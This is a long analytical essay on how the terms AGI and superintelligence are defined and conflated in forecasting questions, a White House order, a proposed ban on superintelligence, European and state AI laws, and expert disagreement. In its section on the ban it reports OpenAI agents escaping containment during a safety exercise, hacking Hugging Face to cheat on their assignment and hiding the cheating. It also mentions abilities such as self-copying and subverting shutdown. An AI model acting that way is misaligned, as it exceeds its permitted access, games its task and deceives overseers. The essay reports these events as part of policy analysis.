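An earlier question to the same panel caused a more basic confusion. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute announced in November 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

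But the experts had predicted what *percentage of panelists* would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that the two are different, as they are in elections. A candidate who is forecast to get 55 percent of the vote might have an 80 or 90 percent chance of winning.

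Two panelists could both arrive at the 23 percent figure while holding different beliefs. One might be certain that the votes will split 28 percent slow, 49 percent moderate and 23 percent rapid. The other might expect everyone to agree, with a 28 percent chance that all choose slow, a 49 percent chance that all choose moderate and a 23 percent chance that all choose rapid. If both report the average share they expect, their answers are identical. Yet the first sees no chance that most panelists will call progress rapid, while the second sees a 23 percent chance.

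One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the design. Because no measurement will show which of three scenarios best fits the world in 2030, asking people to predict the panel's later judgement gives the institute an outcome to score, so it can reward accuracy. The author maintained that the answers could be expressed as the probability that reality best matches a scenario, but agreed that the report should say "best matching" and explain the method.

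This defends the question well, but not the way the institute reported the answers. An expected share of votes equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous, as the second imaginary panelist assumes. The institute accepted the criticism. By 2 December 2025 it had reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its announcement.

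The critic also objected that even the "slow progress" scenario described impressive AI. In it, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Metaculus forecasters did not expect such robots until mid-2032. Someone who expected AI to stagnate still had to choose "slow" as the closest match, and seeing only ambitious options might have raised their expectations. The author replied that a short question can't cover every possibility, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

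That reply exposes another conflation, because the scenario labeled "slow progress" describes a level of capability rather than a speed. Panelists who choose it are predicting almost no progress over five years if they think AI had nearly reached that level in 2025, but substantial progress if they think AI was less capable then.

The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion over votes because experts give the probability that *more than half* of panelists will agree. It still relies on the panel's judgement.

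### Criteria that work and criteria that matter

Anyone can check whether a program has explored 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but hardly anyone cares about the answer. A company could also train a single model specifically on the four items for weakly general AI, and that model might be useless for anything else. When Metaculus opened the "general" AI question in 2020, it was more reasonable to assume that a system able to do everything on such a list could do much else too. The uneven abilities of real AI systems have undermined that assumption.

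Criteria can also become outdated when an achievement turns out to be easier than it sounds. One forecasting question requires an AI that could build a programming system able to write speech-recognition software from scratch. This presumably once sounded like AI that could reproduce itself. Some forecasters now argue that ordinary coding models meet the condition, because speech recognition takes only a short standard program and public data.

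Questions closer to what people care about are harder to settle. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement by "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms because such experts are biased. Another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, depends on whether its creator will feel comfortable calling the system that meets the Metaculus criteria AGI. Its few traders give a 76 percent chance that the creator won't. This is close to what many people want to know about the Metaculus question, but only the creator can check the answer.

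The clearest example of resolution criteria shaping a forecast is Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the large AGI clock on the site's AI page. The market resolves based on a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Its expected year was once 2031, but by May 2026 it was 2046. A Manifold trader who had expected the test to be passed in 2026 gave a plausible explanation for the change, which is that somebody has to bother running the test and companies don't build leading models to pass as human. A visitor who saw the clock would think traders had become much more pessimistic about AI, when they may only have come to doubt that the test will be run and passed soon.

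Something similar may have happened on Metaculus. In February 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By October 2026, the median had moved seven months later, even though AI had progressed faster than most forecasters expected. About 400 more people had joined the forecast by then, so the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind. But of the question's requirements, the robot and the two-hour conversation are the ones that progress in mathematics and programming helps least.

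Forecasters also may not follow the criteria. Some may read only the headline and give a date for AGI in general. The median would then mix forecasts of a robot assembling a Ferrari with forecasts of something much vaguer.

### Better questions

Metaculus uses two thresholds for AGI, but they measure different things, so the gap between their forecast dates is hard to interpret. Varying one requirement at a time would be more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute could keep its definition and ask when AI will outperform the median professional, the 75th percentile and the 90th. Any system that reaches a higher threshold has also reached the lower ones, so the dates must come in order, and the time between them would show how quickly forecasters expect AI to improve. A similar series for cost would show whether they expect early AGI to be too expensive to use.

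Intermediate milestones give forecasters feedback early enough to use. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within weeks, progress was clearly outpacing the forecasts, whereas a forecast for 2050 may go unchecked for decades. However, someone still has to argue from AI's success on eight-hour programming tasks to its ability to do the work of a surgeon or a judge. The criteria must also specify the test conditions, because a model's score can depend heavily on the harness that connects it to the test, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

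Conditional questions suit officials, who need to know what would follow from AGI as well as when it will come. The "five years after AGI" questions need only a link in each headline to one of the Metaculus definitions. Forecasters could then answer each question twice, once for weakly general AI and once for general AI. If the two employment forecasts were nearly the same, the choice of definition wouldn't matter much for labor policy. But conditional questions attract few forecasters (28 for employment), and asking twice as many questions would leave fewer for each one. Nobody can score the forecasts if the condition is never met.

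A panel can judge things that no benchmark measures, such as whether AI does an accountant's job well. But a forecast that relies on a panel is partly a forecast of how its members will vote, and they may have been replaced by 2050 or may be reluctant to declare that AGI has arrived. The institute could reduce this problem by having them vote on one occupation at a time. Panelists who disagree about AGI might still agree that AI outperforms the best tax accountants but can't do the work of a good newspaper editor.

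## Have laws and official documents run the terms together?

Some official documents have run the terms together. A White House order calls all AI "Super Intelligence" but doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence define it in words that also describe AGI, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York avoid both terms, but their substitutes have problems too.

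### An order that changes a name

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Donald Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It gives the new term the definition federal law already uses for artificial intelligence. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by humans, including programs that suggest films.

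The order's reasons for the change concern much more powerful systems. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a passage from the order crediting "today's frontier systems" with letting Americans achieve things that used to be impossible. That fairly describes a model that proves famous theorems, but the order also applies the name to the film recommender, and it gives no reason for extending a claim about the most capable systems into a label for all systems.

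Even so, the order has very little legal effect. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are until someone amends them. A company can't escape a law on AI by calling its product SI. The order also wouldn't extend a ban on superintelligence to film recommenders, since the ban would have its own definition.

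The order could have legal effects later, because it tells Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", along with possible changes to the definition of AI. The 60-day deadline given in Dickey's *AI by any other name?* passed on 28 November, but no proposal seems to be public yet. Wiley expects the changes to affect laws that fund AI research and technical standards. Those laws might stop covering ordinary AI research if Congress adopted a definition limited to frontier systems, but their coverage wouldn't change if it kept the old definition under the new name.

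Misunderstanding is a more immediate risk. Dickey warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not others. For example, the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force recently announced guidance on AI compliance. A small firm that uses software to screen job applicants might see the name and assume the guidance is meant for companies building the most powerful models.

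Government officials haven't settled on one usage. Giella found that the State Department's page on an agreement about AI supply chains calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu says that from next year Congress will use "SI" only for models that have reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. If Lieu is right, federal agencies will use "SI" for all AI while Congress uses it only for the most powerful models.

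The ambiguity already affects what a political claim means. A week before the order, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If superintelligence means AI in general, this is an ordinary remark about a valuable industry and an argument for investing in it. If it means machines far more capable than the best humans, the remark implies that the first country to build one will dominate the others, which might persuade one official to race and another to seek a treaty.

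### A ban on superintelligence that covers AGI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities in many areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

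Most people use "AGI" to mean AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. Researchers usually define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds the best humans, but the first definition in the summary contains neither "far" nor "best". The sponsors therefore propose to ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. They may well want to ban both, but a voter who supports the bill because of its title might not know that it would also ban AGI.

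How much the definition covers depends on which humans set the standard, so a trial could repeat the dispute over what "AGI" means in front of a jury. If the standard is the median adult, a prosecutor could argue that the leading models of late 2026 already qualify, citing Ethan Mollick's judgement that AI has "almost" matched most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. A defence lawyer could reply that Epoch AI's staff would have rejected or revised nearly all the work such models produced for them.

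The clause about easy modification widens the ban further. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's own harness than with a standard one. If a better harness counts as an easy modification, a developer could break the law by releasing a model that becomes good enough to be banned only when connected to somebody else's software. The clause is sensibly meant to keep companies from releasing a banned system with one part missing, but developers would have to predict what every customer might add.

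News reports described a somewhat narrower ban. Roll Call said the bill covers AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", and Common Dreams wrote of programs capable of "surpassing" humans. Either the sponsors raised the threshold between the summary and the bill, or reporters changed "match or exceed" to something closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

Banning AI that matches humans, rather than only AI that exceeds them, would also outlaw a machine exactly as good as people at everything. In practice this should matter less, because AI abilities are so uneven that few real systems would match humans without exceeding them. Replacing "exceeds humans" with "far exceeds the best humans" would change much more, because it would clearly exclude today's models from the ban and leave room for AGI.

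The second definition refers directly to the danger instead of comparing the system with humans. But nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. The answer also depends on what the system can access, since the same model is more dangerous with control of a power grid than without it.

### The precursor traits

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. None of them requires general intelligence. A program that can only design toxins has the first, and a poker program that bluffs arguably has the second. GPT-6 Astra, which won NetHack with software it had written for itself, arguably has the third.

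In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors' announcement supports this, since it referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating, which is deception on almost any definition. When announcing the bill, Casar also said that AI models had already become too powerful to control properly and that Congress should ban AI too powerful to control, which together amount to a call for banning existing models.

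The sponsors might accept this and not see it as an objection. In their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they say they want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On this view, finding the traits in today's systems is a reason to act now. There is also a practical argument for a broad definition, since a law that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late if the system could resist being switched off.

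Casar denies that the bill would stop all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. The bill's summary partly supports him. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction only of superintelligence itself. If the bill treats the precursor traits like these dangerous capabilities, a developer could keep its model once the trait was removed. "Criminalize" would then be too strong a word for what happens to most existing AI, though anyone who tried to get around the prohibitions would still face prison.

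But that remedy won't work for every trait. Any model that can write a convincing liar into a novel has some capacity to deceive, and a developer could hardly remove that capacity without ruining the model's ability to write. Schlangen's criticism is therefore strongest against the trait of deception. The sponsors could answer it by narrowing the trait to a system misleading its own operators about what it is doing, which would cover the OpenAI incident but not the writing of fiction.

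Casar has since set a narrower goal. Reason reports that in November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This would ban the process behind an intelligence explosion, not any level of ability. The table applies each version to five systems, assuming that a single precursor trait is enough.

| System | "Super Intelligence" in the White House order | "Match or exceed" humans | Precursor traits | Recursive self-improvement |
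|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Yes | No | No | No |
| Program that only designs toxins | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leading general model of late 2026 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Only if it works on AI |
| Simple coding assistant used by an AI company | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes, on a broad reading |
| Future AI that far exceeds every expert but never works on AI | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | No |

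The last two rows show the weakness of the narrower ban. If "AI that builds better AI" includes any program that helps an AI company's engineers, the ban covers tools that nobody considers dangerous. If it means AI that improves itself with no human involved, a company could stay within the law by keeping one engineer to approve whatever the machines propose. A workable rule would have to specify how much of the research people must still do. Even a perfect ban on self-improvement would not rule out superintelligence, because human researchers might eventually build it themselves. That would probably take longer, so the ban may still satisfy someone whose main worry is a fast takeoff.

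### Limits on level and limits on speed

A law that limits how capable AI becomes is different from one that limits how quickly it improves. Suppose Congress bans any system above 200 points on some capability scale and also limits growth to 10 points a year. Company A's best model is at 195 and gains 5 points a year, while company B's is at 100 and gains 30. A stays within the growth limit but reaches the cap after a year. B violates the growth limit immediately, although its model is much weaker. B would reach 200 in a little over three years if only the cap applied, whereas under the growth limit alone it would take ten years and could then continue past 200.

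The speed limit controls how fast AI capabilities grow during takeoff, and the ban controls how far they grow. Someone who thinks society could cope with superintelligence given enough time to prepare should want the speed limit, while someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, however slowly it was developed, should want the ban.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to the news site Transformer. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably measure that growth. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.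 On their forecasts, the limits on growth would start after the period when they were most needed.

A speed limit also needs an agreed measure of speed, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that would be hard to find. Reasonable analyses of METR's data put the speed-up at Anthropic anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a law had capped progress at 1.5 times its earlier pace, Anthropic could have obeyed it or broken it by a wide margin, depending on the analysis. Capability is also hard to measure, but a regulator capping it would have to measure only one model at a time and wouldn't need a baseline from years earlier.

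Timing is a further difficulty, because a company learns how capable a model is only after training it, when any large jump in capability has already happened. A rule meant to prevent the jump must therefore apply to what the company expects. The threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy does this, since it applies if the company either observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

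So the word "expected" seems to have decided the outcome. If the threshold had counted only observed speed-ups, Anthropic could have said it was still below it. In an assessment published five days earlier, METR had already attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but it was judging different evidence and was not applying Anthropic's policy.

A threshold based on expectations gives earlier warning, but it relies on the honesty and foresight of the company that applies it. Outsiders can eventually check whether progress sped up, but not what a company's managers expected. An overconfident forecast could also trigger the threshold as easily as a real acceleration. Since this is Anthropic's own policy, the company can rewrite it. A law with a similar threshold would need to specify whose forecast counts.

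### Laws that use neither term

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to the loosest definitions of AGI, but the Act makes no comparison with humans, so a regulator can apply the definition to a chatbot without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

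The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", including testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can argue otherwise and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Unlike a fixed test, a standard set by the best existing models never becomes obsolete. But a model that was among the best in 2025 may be far behind by 2028 and still be just as dangerous.

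California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define a frontier model using a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California gives them 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

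Operations and dollars are much easier to count than intelligence, and a developer can estimate both before training begins, but neither measures what a model can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under California's definition, those are not frontier models. Anthropic would still need a safety framework if even one of its models was above that threshold, but for the models below it, the company wouldn't have to publish the report that California requires for each new frontier model.

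The gap will widen as training methods improve. Suppose each year's improvements cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third. If a model takes slightly more than 10^26 operations this year, one trained next year could match it with about 3 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. After three years, an equally capable model would need only about 4 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold as well. The laws would then apply to the first model but not to later models that match it, unless officials lowered the thresholds or, in Europe, designated the later models individually.

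The revenue threshold leaves a different gap. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars to build superintelligence, sell nothing in the meantime, and so avoid the heaviest duties in both states. That would be a strange omission for a law about catastrophic risk, though lawmakers reasonably wanted to spare small companies the paperwork.

None of these three laws has a trigger for the speed of progress, so a company whose research became ten times as fast because of AI would not meet any legal threshold for that reason alone. The European definition also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market, which are the models most likely to drive an intelligence explosion. California's law addresses this gap better, because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

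The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on tests of capability. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the government uses a secret benchmark to decide which systems count as frontier models and gets access to them before anyone else. The benchmark could cover a powerful model that took little computing to train, and because it is secret, developers can't train a model to do well on its questions. But a developer also can't know in advance whether its model will qualify, and the public can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

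### A contract and an exercise about AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to tie their financial terms to the arrival of AGI, but OpenAI's revenue-share payments now run through 2030. A fixed date suits a contract like this because both companies mainly need to know who gets paid and for how long. If OpenAI built an undisputed AGI in 2028, it would keep paying for two more years. A safety law can't rely on a date because the danger depends on what the machine can do.

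People who advise governments still often start from the word "AGI". Sarma and colleagues report a link between definitions of AGI and policy advice in RAND's 2024 exercises, which Predd, Chessen and Smith wrote about in 2025. That link is a correlation, so it doesn't establish how the definitions affected the advice. Participants who pictured a capable office assistant may already have been less worried about AI, and might have given relaxed advice under any definition. To measure the effect, RAND would have to assign the definitions at random and tell everyone to assume the same arrival date.

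Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan around observable triggers, and they offer two that don't mention AGI: AI that can complete multiweek software projects autonomously, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should make officials reconsider plans that assume AGI is far away. These triggers are better than a company's announcement of AGI, but people could still disagree about whether they have been met. Mollick judged that the leading models can do weeks of human work with proper guidance, so whether the first trigger has already been met depends on how much guidance a system can receive and still count as working autonomously.

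## How much disagreement is left once the terms are separated?

A lot of disagreement is left. Some arguments about AGI disappear once the speakers say what they mean by the term. But two groups that gave nearly the same chance of a clearly defined "powerful AI" by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 100 in the chance they gave of AI causing a catastrophe by then.

### Barring the word

In a *verbal dispute*, two people agree about the facts and disagree only about how to describe them. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), takes an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everyone knows how the man and the squirrel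 moved, so people have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

Often people can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions. The speakers stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that captures some of the original argument. If they find one, the argument was not wholly verbal, or there is at least a closely related real dispute. If they can't, it was probably only about the word. Chalmers allows a rare exception for words so basic that nothing can replace them. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people who gave it up would have no way to state a real moral disagreement.

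Suppose Ana says in December 2026 that AGI is here, and by AGI she means a chatbot that will attempt any question. Ben says AGI is a decade away, and he means a machine that could run a company. They agree to stop saying "AGI", "human-level AI" and "general intelligence". If both expect a machine that could run a company to arrive in about 2036, they have nothing left to disagree about.

But if Ana expects the company manager in 2028, she rejects Ben's claim even in the sense he intended, and they disagree about eight years of progress. Chalmers calls a dispute like this *partly verbal*. Ana might think existing methods need only more computing power and data, while Ben thinks someone has to invent a new kind of system. Sarma and colleagues consider this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. To make progress on it, Ana and Ben would have to watch whether larger models cope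 with unfamiliar problems, because they can't settle it by defining their terms.

The test also exposes false agreement. If Ana and Ben had both said "AGI by 2030", neither would have had a reason to ask what the other meant.

Chalmers notes that a verbal dispute can still matter when a law or a contract uses the word. While OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on AGI, the companies couldn't settle who owed what by dropping the term. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a dispute between philosophers merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. The burden should be lighter in AI forecasting, where two descriptions of nearly the same milestone, HLMI and FAOL, produced dates 69 years apart. Even so, someone has to run the test on the particular speakers, because the same sentence can start a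 verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another.

### The researcher and the economist

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. The researcher is forecasting capability and the economist is forecasting transformation, so we need to ask each of them about all three stages to find out whether they disagree. The table gives invented answers for two researchers and two economists who would make those same public predictions.

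| | AI can do most desk jobs | Most firms use it for them | Major effect on labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who expects slow adoption | 2030 | 2038 | 2045 |
| Researcher who expects fast adoption | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Economist who expects slow adoption | 2030 | 2038 | 2045 |
| Economist who doubts the technology | 2043 | 2044 | 2045 |

The researcher and the economist who both expect slow adoption agree about everything, though a newspaper could present them as opponents. The researcher who expects fast adoption agrees with that economist about what AI will be able to do, but they disagree by 13 years about labor. The two economists would endorse the same statement about 2045 for different reasons. If AI could do most desk jobs in 2031, one economist would have been right so far and the other wrong by more than a decade.

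In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. They also think that as AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to tasks it can't yet do, so the share of valuable work that AI does best need not rise as fast as its abilities. They point out that even the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world because its growth continued for decades, brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year.

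The usual precedent is electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues give reasons not to expect the same delay for AI. Companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also help firms adopt it by learning how an office works and solving problems that come up.

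The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Signing up for a chatbot takes a minute, whereas the gains from electricity came after manufacturers had reorganised their work. The argument that AI could speed up its own adoption is stronger, but it applies mostly to systems more capable than today's. Those systems also wouldn't remove the need for regulatory approval, or for robots where the work is physical.

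Studies of AI at work have had mixed results. Sarma and colleagues describe a field experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4. The consultants completed more tasks, and did them better, when the work was within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse when it was not. Research on the Danish labor market found minimal economic effects through early 2024.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI has become much better at programming since then, so we can't infer from the trial how much it helps programmers now. But the result is a good reason to measure what people produce instead of only asking them whether AI is useful.

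These results fit what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they don't refute the researcher who expects fast adoption. Sarma and colleagues explain that we would see small economic effects both from a technology that will always spread slowly and from one in the early part of a *productivity J-curve*, when firms are paying to reorganise and the benefits haven't appeared yet. Electricity would also have looked disappointing for its first few decades. Both sides can accept every figure above and still disagree about the 2030s, so their dispute is real by Chalmers's test.

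### Disagreement under a shared definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI but not all of it. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risk. Several studies support the conclusion that definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. We don't know how much they do explain, because none of these studies compared people who received definitions with people who didn't.

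The most intensive of these studies is an eight-week debate held in 2023 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

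The institute defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. It defined an "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Worried group |
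|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

If only AI this powerful could cause such a catastrophe, we can estimate the risk once it exists by dividing each group's overall risk by its chance of powerful AI. This gives about 23 percent for the worried group (0.20 ÷ 0.88) and 0.13 percent for the sceptics (0.0012 ÷ 0.90). Dividing group medians gives only approximate figures, but the difference is clear. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of powerful AI this century, but their estimates of the risk once it exists differed by a factor of roughly 170.

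Some of that difference may come from disagreement about takeoff speed, which Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, suspects is what the whole dispute is really about. The groups' dates for AI displacing humans are 405 years apart, and someone who expects AI to remain only a little better than people for centuries has less reason to fear it this century. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found disagreements that could remain even if people agreed on takeoff speed. These were about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

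The question about displacement also allowed verbal disputes. One reader asked whether it covers people who choose to follow AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests. Someone who expects this by 2050 could give either date, depending on whether they count it as displacement.

Widening the definition of harm brought the groups much closer. The last row of the table includes extinction, the loss of half the human population and very low well-being within the next thousand years. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and the sceptics gave such harm a 30 percent chance, so it would be wrong to say they think AI is safe.

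Eight weeks of argument barely moved the forecasts for 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be why the forecasts moved so little. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

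The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the debate can't show how common such disagreement is. Most of the questions won't have answers until 2030. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. The OpenAI agents that escaped containment during a safety exercise in 2026 may be such a demonstration, but nobody seems to have published whether the participants changed their minds.

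The groups' forecasting records so far don't settle the argument about 2100. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether accuracy in the short run is linked to forecasts about the long run, as its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall.

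A larger survey also gave everyone the same definition of AGI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which many writers would call superintelligence.

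Opinion was still split, with 42 percent of respondents agreeing that AGI is too far away to worry about and 35 percent agreeing that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field found that such beliefs tend to go together. People who see future AI as a tool without goals of its own are more likely to think it can be turned off and that others overstate the risks. Those who see it as an agent that might resist control are more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, agreement with the statement about turning AI off averaged 1.3 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics.

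There were only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship, so that contrast may be exaggerated. A low response rate makes the other percentages uncertain too. One disagreement in the survey may also be partly verbal. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. Those answers are consistent, because whether people think a risk is overstated depends on whose estimate they have in mind. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could think that a colleague who says 99 percent is overstating it, and still want more safety research.

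Interviews can reveal more about people's reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviewers gave everyone the same definition of "intelligence explosion" when the term first came up.

The researchers used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" almost interchangeably. One defended "singularity" because it suggests an event horizon beyond which nobody can see, which is Vinge's meaning rather than Good's. Conflating these terms doesn't seem to have caused the main disagreement, however. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

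Field and colleagues heard several explanations for this split. Company researchers had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and their employers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism and that raising the subject risks making them look like crackpots. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. These reasons concern evidence and incentives, and agreeing on definitions would not remove any of them.

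On one point, some participants agreed but used different words. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability creativity, others called it research taste, and two said the difficult part was recognising which ideas are good. The sample was small and not random, and one researcher developed the categories alone, so the interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view.

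In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of disagreements by using several language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causes and values. On existential risk and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about causes and forecasts. Definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as genuine human connection.

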